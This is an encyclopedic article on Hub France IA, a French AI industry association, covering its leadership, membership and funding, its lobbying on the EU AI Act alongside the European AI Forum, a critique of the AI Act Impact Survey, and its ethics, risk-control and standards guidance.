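# Hub France IA: the French AI industry association and the EU AI Act

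## The association, its members and its leaders since 2017

Hub France IA (the Hub) is a Paris-based nonprofit association that promotes the use of artificial intelligence by French and European organisations. Its members include AI startups, large companies that use AI, public bodies, schools, consultancies and law firms. It publishes guides and white papers, holds events and takes part in publicly backed AI projects. It also lobbies on AI law, partly through a body it co-founded, the European AI Forum, which brings together national AI associations. Most of its lobbying has concerned the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk.

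Hub France IA was created in 2017 as an association under the law of 1901, according to its December 2023 presentation, *Fédérer les acteurs français de l’IA*. That French law lets people pool their knowledge or work for any lawful purpose other than sharing profits, so the Hub can employ staff and charge for services but cannot pay out a surplus to its members. The Hub's stated aim is to speed up the adoption of "responsible, ethical and sovereign" AI across the economy. In *IA, Démocratie & Souveraineté* (Cronel, Epalle and colleagues, 2026), a Hub working group defined sovereignty as a people's capacity to set the course of its own society without depending on foreign or private interests.

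### The founders and the France IA strategy

Françoise Soulié-Fogelman is the only founder named by an outside body. *Françoise Soulie Fogelman*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site, describes her as a co-founder and scientific adviser of the Hub. A computer scientist and mathematician, she taught at the University of Paris XI-Orsay, founded the character-recognition company Mimetics and helped manage KXEN, a software firm that SAP later bought.

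Antoine Couret, the Hub's president until about the end of 2023, is the obvious candidate for another co-founder, but the evidence is thin. ActuIA's *Antoine Couret*, a profile in the French AI trade press, describes him as the founder of ALEIA, an AI platform company, and as president of the Hub, but doesn't mention him founding the Hub. Caroline Chopinaud, the managing director, used similar words in Hub France IA's January 2024 newsletter, *L’IA au coeur des strategies des entreprises* (2024). She thanked Couret for having built the Hub over five years, but dated the association's work back six. If both numbers are exact, someone else led the Hub for its first year, though she may have been rounding.

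The Hub also shares its name and founding year with a government programme. On 21 March 2017 the government of President François Hollande presented a national strategy called France IA, prepared by 17 groups that had met since 20 January. In its press kit, *La stratégie IA en France* (2017), the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche promised a France IA strategic committee, shared research infrastructure and a public-private consortium to find or create an interdisciplinary AI centre. One of the 17 groups had mapped French AI laboratories, startups and investors, and the government committed to maintaining that map through two initiatives with private partners, a directory named "France is AI" and an online observatory. These measures do not include a new industry association.

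However, the Hub has circumstantial ties to the strategy. François Taddei, who directed the Centre de recherche interdisciplinaire in Paris, spoke on a panel at the March 2017 event, and the Hub later gave the centre's address as its head office. The Hub also took up the mapping of French AI startups and has published its own map since 2020. The association probably came out of the same circle of people as the strategy, but these ties do not show that the government created it or that any of the strategy's working groups turned into it.

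### Presidents and managing director

Rim Tehraoui succeeded Couret as president, probably before the end of 2023. ActuIA's *Hub France IA* puts her appointment in 2024, but ActuIA seems to have dated it by the announcement. The governance slide of the Hub's December 2023 presentation already has the feminine title "Présidente". By January 2024 the Hub was calling Tehraoui its "new" president and crediting her and the board with a finished road map for the year.

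Chopinaud has served under both. She holds a doctorate in computer science and AI from the Université Pierre et Marie Curie and became director in June 2022, according to ActuIA's *Caroline Chopinaud*. She signed the new year's message in Hub France IA's *Bonne annee 2023* (2023) as managing director, a year before Tehraoui's presidency became public. The credits of the white paper by Cronel and colleagues list Tehraoui as president (and chief executive of a company called Aryam) and Chopinaud as managing director in April 2026. In July 2026, *Carte d’identité 2026* (2026), from the Paris-area technology cluster Systematic Paris-Region, still listed Chopinaud under the Hub's name as vice-president for skills in the cluster's AI branch. Nothing suggests that either woman has left her post since then, but April 2026 is the last date for which both posts are certain.

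### Governance and the working groups

Members meet once a year in a general assembly to discuss the association's actions and positions. A board of directors, which the Hub renews every three years, guides strategy alongside the president. The Hub also relies on a scientific committee and a network of independent experts for what its 2025 brochure, *Uniting the national AI ecosystem*, calls "neutrality and rigor". According to Hub France IA's *IA frugale* (2025), about 80 people attended the assembly of 23 June 2025 at the premises of La Poste, the French postal group. They reviewed the work of 2024 and heard about projects for the next two years.

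Most of the Hub's published work comes from its working groups, which only members may join. Consultancies and companies lend their employees' time to these groups, and some lead them: the consultancy mc2i runs the one on human resources. The Hub has 11 groups on its website:

- regulatory monitoring
- the AI Act "compass", in which lawyers and engineers explain the law to businesses
- AI security
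- environment
- ethics
- generative AI
- industrial maintenance
- health
- human resources
- transport and logistics, which has set up a separate association, AI Cargo Foundation
- voice and language

The 2025 brochure adds one on democracy and sovereignty.

Hub France IA's working groups run in phases. The maintenance group began its third phase in October 2025 and planned to hold one plenary meeting a month for six months, according to the association's *Quel modele IA pour les entreprises* (2025). Participants would decide during the meetings whether to produce interviews, a conference series or a white paper. The previous phase had produced two webinars.

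The Hub's group on AI and democracy shows the path from idea to publication. In *Quelle energie a l'AI Action Summit !* (February 2025), Hub France IA asked which members would contribute to two possible new groups, one on AI and democracy and the other on AI, jobs and the economy. The democracy group settled its definitions and tested them in exploratory interviews. It then questioned experts from public bodies, business and civil society, and sent an online questionnaire to the Hub's member and partner companies. Cronel and colleagues report that by January 2026 the group had held more than 30 interviews and collected more than 40 replies. The group drafted the text jointly and passed it to an internal review committee.

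The group used commercial chatbots for transcription, literature summaries and finding common themes. It found that these tools produced inexact quotations and made unusual opinions sound more typical, so its members checked every result by hand. They concluded that the work had shifted from producing text to verifying it.

The same white paper's drafting committee consisted of the group's leader, two heads of AI companies and a director at La Poste. Tehraoui and another board member sat on the review committee with a senior gendarmerie officer and the head of a software company. The firm Sigma Nova was the project's main partner, and its co-founder, who had promoted the initiative, also contributed to the paper. Under a disclaimer, the Hub alone is responsible for the content. A Hub white paper is thus an official position of the association, written by members with a professional interest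 in the subject and approved by its leadership. Forty replies from a self-selected group of members and partners cannot represent French business as a whole.

### How many members

The Hub has given several figures for its size, but they count different things and do not show a single growth trend. In 2023 it had more than 130 members, which Chopinaud described as startups, institutions, schools, law firms, large groups and smaller companies, all of them organisations. The 2025 brochure gives "300+ members", but a later slide shows that this total includes volunteer experts as well as organisations. The Hub's English home page, *Federating French AI players*, lists more than 200 member organisations and, in the same line, more than 800 members. The larger number presumably refers to individuals, such as employees who attend working groups, but further down the page the 800 are described as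 "members and partners". ActuIA reports 150 members and partners together.

The only membership figure that can be compared over time is the number of organisations, which rose by about half, from over 130 in 2023 to over 200 on the undated home page. The home page also mentions more than 160 startups. If these are all among the 200 organisations, startups make up most of the membership by number, although large groups such as La Poste are far more visible in the Hub's governance. The brochure calls the Hub "France's Largest AI Community" but gives no figures for any rival. The Hub's online map of 597 French AI startups and suppliers is not a list of members, since companies enter it through a separate form.

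### Money and lobbying declarations

The Hub told the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby the European institutions, that all its funding in 2020 came from its members. LobbyFacts' *Hub France IA*, which republishes the register's data, dates the Hub's first registration to 4 April 2018, two months after a meeting on AI with Andrus Ansip, then a vice-president of the European Commission. For 2019 the Hub declared lobbying costs of €9,999 and six lobbyists, each spending a quarter of their time on lobbying, equivalent to 1.5 full-time posts. The sum was the top of the register's lowest cost band at the time, so it is better read as a ceiling than an exact amount. Even that ceiling could not have paid for 1.5 posts in Paris, so either volunteers did most of the lobbying or the declaration left out staff costs.

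The Hub registered as a non-governmental organisation, although the register has a separate category for trade and business associations and the Hub's members include many companies with a commercial stake in AI rules. France has its own register of lobbyists, run by the Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique, a public ethics authority. It is unconfirmed whether the Hub is listed there.

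Since 2020 the Hub has had other sources of support besides dues. Companies, including Sigma Nova, have sponsored particular pieces of work. The Hub also sells its members places on shared stands at trade fairs. In 2025 a startup paid €3,500 before tax for a corner at the VivaTech show in Paris, and €4,990 for nine square metres at Global Industrie in Lyon. Some of that money goes to the fairs' organisers, and the Hub's margin, if any, is not public.

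The Hub also takes part in projects with public backing. It steers Pack IA, a scheme that helps small and medium-sized companies adopt AI. It is a partner in DeployAI, the European project behind AI-on-Demand, a platform where companies and researchers can get AI tools and datasets in one place. In December 2023 the Hub expected its role in the project to involve tracking what European companies need from AI. CYBIAH, a European innovation hub for the Paris region, helps small companies and local authorities with cybersecurity and AI, and in 2025 the Hub was recruiting suppliers for its catalogue of services. The 2025 brochure also lists ALT-EDIC, a European consortium for language technology, in connection with spreading large language models among startups. It also lists AI Factory France, the French part of an EU network that gives companies access to supercomputers.

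The share of public money in the Hub's income is unknown, because neither the 2023 presentation nor the 2025 brochure contains a budget, and taking part in a project does not prove that the Hub was paid for it. The Hub has come to both lobby the state and work with it. The 2023 presentation lists "lobbying" of the European institutions and the French president's office among the Hub's achievements for 2023, and also describes the Hub as helping the government carry out its national AI strategy.

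### The AI Act in outline

Much of the Hub's policy work has concerned Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. The Act regulates AI mainly by use, so the same technique can carry no duties in a video game and heavy ones in a hiring tool. Its strictest provision, Article 5, bans practices including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and, with narrow exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools.

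High-risk systems rank below banned ones, and companies may sell and use them under strict conditions. Annex III lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and border control. Annex I covers products that already had EU safety rules, such as machinery, lifts and medical devices. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. An Annex III system falls outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

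For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act mostly requires that people be able to find out that they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content. It imposes almost no duties for most other AI systems.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, because nobody can predict all their uses. Their developers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also evaluate risks and report incidents.

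The Hub's members include both providers and deployers of AI systems, which have different duties under the Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a startup sells a bank software that ranks job applications, the startup is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Before selling the software, the startup must manage its risks, check its training data, write the technical documentation and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The bank must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell its employees' representatives before using such a tool on staff. If the bank puts its own brand on the software or modifies it substantially, it becomes a provider and takes on the heavier duties.

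The Act states many of these requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such terms into methods and tests. The European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, with experts sent by national bodies such as AFNOR in France. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Standards are voluntary, but a company without one must work out for itself what "appropriate" means and defend its answer, which can be the most expensive part of the law for a small provider.

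The legislators staggered the duties over three years:

| Date in the original Act | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force, with no duties yet for companies |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; duty to give staff adequate knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for Annex III high-risk systems; transparency rules |
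| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products |

Member states also originally had until August 2026 to each have at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The first three dates in the table did not change. In July 2026, days before the Annex III duties were to start, the EU postponed both high-risk dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

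## Lobbying while the AI Act was written, 2020–2024

The Hub did much of its lobbying on the AI Act alongside similar associations in other EU countries. In June 2020, on the last day of Croatia's presidency of the Council of the EU, it launched the European AI Forum with the Croatian association CroAI and the German association KI Bundesverband. The Council represents the member states, which take turns holding its presidency for six months. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a Dutch research-sharing site, the founders first planned a conference towards the end of each presidency, where AI entrepreneurs would meet policymakers. The European Commission was then consulting on a white paper about regulating AI. Simmonds (2020), in *CroAI Sends Brussels Key Guidelines for Legislative Framework on AI*, reported on 7 June that CroAI had just submitted its own advice.

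### From conference to permanent lobby

Other members of the Forum describe its origins slightly differently. KI Bundesverband's *European Policy* page calls the German association "the initiator", and the Netherlands AI Coalition calls itself one of the initiators. The Hub claims only to be a co-founder, which fits ActuIA's *Retrouvez le replay de la sixième édition du « European AI Forum »*.

The Hub ran the fifth conference from Paris on 30 June 2022, as France's own presidency ended. The Netherlands AI Coalition announced a round table there on the risks of AI in banking and finance. Nine national associations organised the sixth conference that December. According to the Netherlands AI Coalition's *European AI Forum*, the speakers at the seventh included Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, and Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament. Marie-Aude Aufaure, a scientific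 adviser to the Hub, was also on the programme.

The Forum became a legal entity in 2023, as an international nonprofit based in Brussels, according to b2match's *European AI Forum* profile. Sifted's *European AI startups have a new lobbying group in Brussels* (2023) almost certainly describes the same group, and dates its launch to 22 May, shortly before the final negotiations on the AI Act. At the end of 2023, its nine members were the three founders and associations from Austria, Bulgaria, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Slovenia. By August 2025, it had ten full members and three associates (European AI Forum, 2025).

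The Forum says it represents more than 2,000 AI entrepreneurs. The Dutch coalition says the 2,000 members include large companies, other organisations and individual experts, so the number of entrepreneurs is probably lower.

### The AI Act Impact Survey

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its impact assessment estimated that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk. The Hub and its partners challenged that estimate with the *AI Act Impact Survey*, a survey of startups and investors published on 12 December 2022. The Munich organisation appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, started the project and wrote the report. The Hub, KI Bundesverband and the Austrian, Dutch, Polish and Swedish AI bodies distributed the questionnaires. Françoise Soulié-Fogelman and Chloé Plédel, who handled European projects at the Hub, contributed to the report, and Caroline Chopinaud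 co-signed its foreword.

From mid-October to mid-November 2022, 113 startups and other AI developers in six countries answered a questionnaire. Fifteen venture capital firms filled in a separate one, starting in early November. It closed in early December according to the report, but in mid-November according to the slides that appliedAI released with the report.

| Question | Main result | Answers |
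|---|---|---|
| Is your main product high-risk? | 33% yes, up to about 50% with unsure cases | 113 |
| Is your system general-purpose AI? | 45% yes | 112 |
| How will the Act affect your company? | 51% slower development; about 12% leaving the EU or stopping AI work; about 16% a positive effect | 142 (several allowed) |
| What will compliance cost you? | Half between €160,000 and €330,000; nearly 20% more | 63 |
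| How will the Act affect European AI startups' competitiveness? (investors) | 73% expect it to fall | 14 |

Startups rated data governance and risk management as the hardest requirements, and found record keeping, human oversight and technical documentation more manageable. Most said they wanted practical guidance and expert advice, and 76 wanted extra funding.

The comparison with the Commission's estimate, which got the most attention, has several weaknesses. The Commission was estimating a share of all AI systems, while the survey covered each company's flagship product. Startups may well cluster in regulated fields such as health, in which case both figures could be right. Respondents also classified their own products, using a summary of a draft law that 35% of them had not studied before. They answered before the Council adopted its own version of the Act on 6 December.

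Recruitment was another source of bias. The questionnaires went out through associations that were already lobbying on the Act, and companies worried about the law had more reason to reply. appliedAI acknowledged that the sample covered only a fraction of Europe's AI startups, which one 2019 count put at 1,600 including British ones, and that nobody had checked how well respondents understood the Act. appliedAI did not discuss the bias from recruiting through its partners' networks.

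The question about cost included the Commission's own estimates, which were €193,000–330,050 for a company without a quality management system and €159,000–202,000 for a company with one. The startups therefore saw these figures before giving their own. People asked for a number they do not know tend to stay close to one they have just seen, so the agreement between the two sets of estimates is poor evidence that either is right. One French startup declined to guess, saying that it had four staff and nobody in charge of quality.

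The investors also read a leading introduction, which stated that about 38% of startups expected to be high-risk and another 17% or so might be. Both figures were higher than the final results. The 73% figure cannot come from 14 answers, since ten would be 71% and eleven 79%. Eleven out of 15 would fit, but either way the finding is based on about a dozen firms.

The share of startups thinking of leaving the EU or giving up AI also differs between the executive summary (16%) and the body (around 12%). Different denominators could explain this, because 18 answers are 16% of 113 companies but just under 13% of 142 answers. appliedAI did not explain the difference. Plédel, quoted beside the lower figure, warned that the slowdown "could crush the AI ecosystem in the EU".

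The report's longest case study, an interview with a healthcare startup, also complicates the argument. The company was developing software to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive care. Under existing medical device rules, it already expected to pay €300,000–400,000 for certification and wait about a year. It had also dropped a project to reduce wasted blood donations because hospitals' data protection officers could not give it access to the data. The startup feared that the AI Act would add to these burdens but could not say by how much.

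Klein, who co-wrote the survey, presented the results at the Forum's December conference. Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) reported them along with the dissenting view of an investor, Herman Kienhuis of the AI fund Curiosity, who said that the fund was not avoiding high-risk applications and that compliance could be a selling point.

appliedAI and its partners drew six recommendations from the survey:

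- keep European competitiveness at the centre of the debate
- narrow the high-risk criteria until they cover close to 5–15% of systems
- take account of startups that provide general-purpose AI
- prevent bottlenecks in outside conformity assessments
- design regulatory sandboxes that help innovation
- update the EU's coordinated AI plan around startups' needs and cut compliance costs

The second recommendation treated the Commission's forecast as a target. If more systems than expected pose serious risks, that could equally justify budgeting for more supervision. The Hub later said it and its German partners had presented the survey to the Commission.

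### The February 2023 position paper

Hub France IA set out its demands in *Position paper on general approach of the proposed Artificial intelligence Act* (2023), a response to the Council's text of December 2022. The paper had thirty co-signatories, according to the Hub's press release, *Un Position Paper sur l’AI Act pour porter d’une seule voix* (2023). They supported the Act as long as it produced AI that was trustworthy, sovereign, respectful of citizens and useful to business and the public sector.

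Much of the paper concerned general-purpose AI. The Council wanted to apply the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might become part of a high-risk system, and to let the Commission adapt the details later. The Hub objected that the developers of a pre-trained model often cannot foresee its uses, particularly when many people build an open-source component together on a site such as GitHub. It asked for duties scaled to the provider's situation, to spare startups.

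It also warned of a reversed burden of proof. Under the Council's text, a provider could avoid the high-risk requirements if it expressly ruled out high-risk uses and did so in good faith. If a customer ignored the exclusion, the provider had to stop the misuse or meet the requirements. A small company that released a general image-recognition model could therefore have to answer for a hospital's decision to use it in diagnosis.

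On the definition of AI, the Hub saw advantages in the Council's removal of a list of techniques, because each change to the list could have disrupted the market. But it found the new reference to "autonomy" vague and said the term blurred the line between systems that analyse and systems that decide. It also preferred "learning" to "machine learning".

The Hub welcomed an exemption for high-risk systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. It questioned listing AI used in life and health insurance as high-risk. The English version of its position paper uses the phrase "valuation and underwriting", but the French original, *Position paper sur l’orientation générale de la proposition de règlement* (2023), has "tarification", or pricing. The Hub also wanted the law to require "validation" rather than "validation by testing", and to leave the method to harmonised standards. It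 regretted what it called the withdrawal of these standards as a way to comply, although the Council's text still presumed that systems following them complied.

The Hub approved of regulatory sandboxes, priority access to them for small companies, tests in real-world conditions and lower penalties for smaller firms. But it wanted the definition of a sandbox to let authorities grant exceptions to the rules for a set time and on a defined sample, after which the company would have to comply in full. Its reasoning rested partly on Article 37-1 of the French constitution, which allows experimental laws only with a limited purpose and duration.

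The paper also supported the Council's timetable, under which the rules would apply after three years instead of two and would cover systems already on the market only if their design or purpose changed significantly. Among other provisions, it welcomed transparency about emotion recognition and a duty to check data for bias. The paper did not reject the law, and on several points the Hub was defending the Council's draft against later changes.

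The paper's named contributors include La Poste, the railway company SNCF, the Institut catholique de Paris and the companies Numalis, DreamQuark and RSight. Bertrand Cassar of La Poste coordinated the working group. Some demands suited these organisations' businesses. La Poste's banking arm owns CNP Assurances, one of France's largest life insurers, and DreamQuark sold AI software to financial companies, so both had reason to care about insurance pricing. A rule requiring "validation by testing" could have put Numalis at a disadvantage, because it sells tools that check neural networks with mathematical methods. Large organisations such as La Poste and SNCF stood to gain from lenient treatment of systems already in use. The Hub did not publish who proposed which demand, so these overlaps show only that the organisations had an interest in the outcome.

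### The dispute over foundation models

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose direct duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. French opposition grew that autumn. Le Monde (2023) named President Emmanuel Macron, the startup Mistral AI and the digital industry association Numeum among those raising concerns. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed statutory rules for these models, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

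Fourteen AI specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, attacked that position in Le Monde. In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), they argued that exempting foundation models would leave the companies building on them to answer for faults they could not fix. They also expected European industry and small companies to become dependent on the most powerful model developers.

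The Hub had members on both sides of this conflict. Startups that train models would benefit from lighter duties, while banks, insurers and software companies that buy models needed documentation from their suppliers. The Hub's February paper had tended to favour the developers, but it was responding to a different proposal, which would have imposed the full high-risk requirements on them.

It is unclear what the Hub said when the dispute peaked. Hub France IA does not describe what it asked for when it lobbied the French president's office that year, but it says it passed its views to members of parliament through the Forum during the final negotiations. The December 2023 issue of *La newsletter du Hub* and the Hub's January 2024 newsletter do not mention the dispute. Both consist mainly of events and members' news, so the Hub could have made a statement elsewhere. It may have backed the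 government, opposed it or stayed out of the argument because its members disagreed.

The European AI Forum did welcome the deal that negotiators reached, including its research exemption, real-world testing and fines adjusted to company size, in *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023), dated 10 December. However, its president, Daniel Abbou of KI Bundesverband, criticised the creation of a separate class of models "with systemic risk". None of the three officers quoted came from the Hub, so Abbou's criticism cannot be taken as the Hub's view.

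### The demands and the adopted law

The final Act met some of the Hub's February 2023 demands and rejected others:

| Subject | The Hub's position | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Clarify "autonomy"; avoid "machine learning" | Article 3 keeps "varying levels of autonomy" and does not mention machine learning |
| General-purpose AI | Graduate the duties; do not assume that developers can foresee every use | A separate chapter with lighter duties, fewer for open-source models and more for models with systemic risk |
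| Systems with a minor role in decisions | Keep the "purely accessory" exemption | Article 6(3) exempts systems without significant risk, but never those that profile people |
| Life and health insurance | Doubts about listing it as high-risk | Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals |
| Testing | Require only "validation" | Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance |
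| Harmonised standards | Use them to show compliance | Article 40 presumes that systems following them comply |
| Sandboxes | Let authorities grant temporary exceptions | Article 57 protects participants acting in good faith from fines, but gives no general waiver |
| Systems already on the market | Cover them only after significant changes | Article 111 does so, with a 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities |
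| Supervision | Fewer governance bodies | A new AI Office, AI Board, advisory forum and scientific panel |

The Hub lost most clearly on insurance, testing and the number of supervisory bodies. It got much of what it wanted on general-purpose AI. The Act does not apply the full high-risk requirements to a model just because someone might use it in a high-risk system, and a company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of the resulting high-risk system. But the duties increase mainly with a model's capabilities, while the Hub had asked for them to depend on the provider's situation.

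These matches do not prove that the Hub influenced the law. The Council had already proposed the exemption for accessory outputs and the lenient treatment of existing systems before the Hub endorsed them. Harmonised standards have long been part of EU product law. Others also objected to the Council's rules on general-purpose AI: Maria Staszkiewicz, president of the European Digital Finance Association, told the Forum's December 2022 conference that they went against the Act's risk-based logic. The European Commission noted that the deal matched the French National Assembly's position on sandboxes and help for small companies. The Forum said in December 2023 that legislators had taken up "several recommendations", but it did not identify them, so the claim is impossible to check.

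By February 2024 the Hub had turned from the wording of the Act to its application. Hub France IA's *Intelligence Artificielle Générative* (2024), a list of 40 proposed measures, asked for a balanced and gradual introduction of the law and practical help for both providers and users of AI. It also asked that companies report problems to the authorities, so that the most troublesome provisions could be changed through delegated acts, which let the Commission amend parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Delegated acts allow fewer changes than this request implied. The Commission can use them to adjust the list of high-risk uses or the threshold for the most powerful models, but changing the main duties or their dates takes a new law.

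## Ethics papers, standards work and compliance guidance, 2022–2026

The Hub's working groups began writing practical guidance while the AI Act was still a draft. Their early papers covered risk control and ethics, and companies could use them whatever the final law required. After the EU adopted the Act, the groups began writing about its categories, dates and duties.

### Risk controls from three banks

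AI and audit specialists from BNP Paribas, La Banque Postale and Société Générale wrote Hub France IA's *Risk Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022). Banks already had experience in this area because financial supervisors required them to manage "model risk", the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse.

Each bank began by listing the risks at five stages: setting the business objective, preparing the data, building the model, installing it in the bank's IT systems and handing it over to staff. For every risk it noted the people involved, the type of damage (financial, operational, reputational or regulatory) and some possible controls. The banks met twice a month to share their experience and merged their lists into one of 35 risks, according to Bonnier (2023), in *Contrôle des risques IA*, a set of slides from Société Générale. They then chose ten for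 their importance and their close link to AI:

- a system that does not fit the business need
- poorly managed use of protected or sensitive data in training
- undetected bias from the input data
- misinterpreted data
- models that go on learning while in use
- results that nobody can explain
- deployment without enough security and control
- missing performance indicators or monitoring
- a poor handover to the staff who will use the system
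- unclear roles and responsibilities

The banks proposed ways to estimate and reduce each risk, using a structure they call three lines of defence. The first line is the model's owner, usually a business manager, who is responsible for its documentation and monitoring. The second is an independent team that reviews the model. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the first two and sometimes builds an alternative model to challenge the results.

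Credit scoring shows why an outside reviewer helps. A bank only finds out whether a customer repays if it grants the loan, so a model trained on past loans has no repayment data for the applicants the bank rejected. Its scores for people like them may be wrong, even if it performs well on the bank's records. The paper mentions a partial remedy, "reject inference", which brings rejected applications into the training data.

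The paper offers its method to other industries, but it bases the controls on expert opinion and does not measure how well they work. A startup with no internal audit cannot copy the three lines of defence. The choice of ten risks also reflects the banks' own habits, because they considered poor documentation and overfitting (when a model memorises its training data) less common in finance, where modelling discipline is strict. A less experienced company might need to put both near the top of its list.

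The same group published a longer sequel, *Opérationnaliser la gestion des risques des systèmes d'Intelligence Artificielle*, in July 2024. Hub France IA's 140-page *Les risques de l'IA Générative* is devoted to generative AI, which the 2022 paper barely addressed.

### The ethics guide

The Hub's ethics group started in 2017. In 2021 it turned to helping companies prepare for the future AI Act, and it published a first guide in May 2023. The second edition, *L'IA Éthique en pratique* (2024), takes account of generative AI and the adopted Act. Its coordinators were Benoît Duchemann of the firm AIthics, Thomas Souverain of the public employment service France Travail and Pierre Monget of the Hub. The contributors included researchers at INRIA and LORIA, lawyers from Fidal, a gendarmerie officer and staff from La Poste and several AI companies.

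The ethics group reworked existing principles from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and from Numeum, the French digital industry association, whereas the banks had started from their own risks. The Hub and Numeum had already worked together on Numeum's *Guide pratique pour des IA éthiques* (2021), which lists Gaëlle Pinson, then the Hub's director general, among its partners.

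The Hub's version has seven principles: safety, sustainable impact, autonomy, human responsibility, explainability, fairness and privacy. Each has sub-principles with a definition and a checklist. For each checklist item, the project team says whether it applies to the project and, if so, whether they have dealt with it. A separate grid arranges the recommendations by stage, from the first idea to the system's retirement. The team compares its current practice with the grid and makes a plan to close the gaps.

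Many of the items are specific recommendations. Designers should show users the confidence interval around a result and let the system hand control back to a person when its data are compromised. Anyone anonymising a dataset should remove rare values, such as an age over 100, because they can identify someone. A company that builds on another firm's model should ask about its training data and record the dates of the request and any reply, so that it can show it asked even if the supplier refuses to answer.

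Other items are harder to apply. One is a suggestion to estimate, where possible, the percentages of a system's foreseeable uses that are beneficial and harmful, and to set a threshold. These percentages don't reflect severity, because one use that kills people may outweigh many that save a few minutes.

The group did not want companies to treat the grid as a box-ticking exercise. It noted that the principles can conflict, for instance when a more reliable result requires more personal data. It said companies should discuss such choices with the people affected and record the reasons for each decision, but it gave no rule for deciding between principles.

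The guide also contains legal slips. Its introduction says France still has to transpose the Act, although an EU regulation applies directly. For transparency duties, one checklist cites Article 52 of the Commission's 2021 proposal rather than Article 50 of the final law.

### Workshops on standards

Harmonised standards were supposed to supply the technical detail missing from both the Act and the ethics guides. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts them, and French participants join through AFNOR's national AI commission. Marion Ho-Dac, a law scholar at the Université d'Artois, described this process in *Bulletin No 120* (2023) of AfIA, the French association of AI researchers, and warned that representatives of large technology companies, many of them non-European, dominated the working groups.

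AFNOR and the Hub tried to interest more French companies in this work, with support from the startup association France Digitale. Their 16-month project began in October 2022 as part of a wider government programme on secure and reliable AI. Participants met online and could comment anonymously on a shared board. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024) reports the results.

The Hub held six workshops in 2023, with 163 attendances, on risk, ethics, compliance, the relationship between law and standards, and the environment. It later listed nine workshops with more than 200 participants among its achievements for that year, but three of the nine took place in 2022. The nine had 251 attendances in total, which counts anyone who came to several sessions more than once.

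From these discussions, the organisers graded how well prepared companies were:

| Subject | Companies using AI | Companies supplying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training and responsibility | Low | Medium |
| Bias | Low | High |
| Regulation and data governance | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability and transparency | Medium | No grade |
| Environmental impact | No grade | Low |

The organisers based the grades on their impressions and did not test anyone's knowledge. Suppliers were rated "high" on bias largely because they said they were aware of it. Their comments on cost are more useful, as they said that small companies would struggle to pay for standards and then to apply them. Smaller organisations also had trouble working out which standards were relevant to them. AFNOR and the Hub recommended a catalogue of AI risks, trust criteria that startups could realistically measure, and a document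 explaining how the AI Act fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

They wrote that all high-risk systems would need an examination by a notified body, an outside assessor approved by the authorities. This claim could have alarmed those same startups. Under the Act, however, providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, carry out the assessment themselves. The Hub's banking group had described the requirement more accurately in 2022.

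The Hub also reported taking part in AFNOR's standardisation group. It did not say which drafts it worked on, so its influence on the standards is unknown.

### Frugal AI and the planned label

The last workshop, in April 2023, covered the environmental impact of AI. Suppliers wanted a common way to measure it, and the organisers recommended a life-cycle assessment designed for AI systems. On 28 June 2024 AFNOR published Spec 2314, a general framework for measuring and reducing AI's environmental impact. Its subject is "frugal" AI, which uses only the resources a task requires. An AFNOR Spec is voluntary and quicker to produce than a full standard, and following one does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

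The ethics group's second edition refers readers to the Spec and similarly advises teams to check first whether a method with less impact than AI would work. Teams that do need AI can reuse a trained model, compress it or choose a smaller one. The group suggests that a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) is sometimes the best choice. It is unclear what the Hub contributed to the text of Spec 2314.

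The Hub's roadmap for 2024 also included a "trustworthy AI" label. There is no sign that the Hub issued it. In a 2025 guide, the Hub reviewed its work on trust, including the output of five working groups, and did not mention a label. A credible label would need a pass mark and someone to check applicants, whereas the ethics guide relies on companies assessing themselves.

### The AI Act calendar

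In July 2024 the Hub's AI Act "compass" group condensed the new law into a one-page calendar, Hub France IA's *AI Act – Dates clés* (2024). Above the legal deadlines, it set out what a company should do:

1. Map its AI systems and general-purpose models.
2. Classify the risk of each one and the company's own role.
3. List the duties that follow.
4. Withdraw or change banned systems.
5. Bring models and high-risk systems into compliance as their deadlines arrive.

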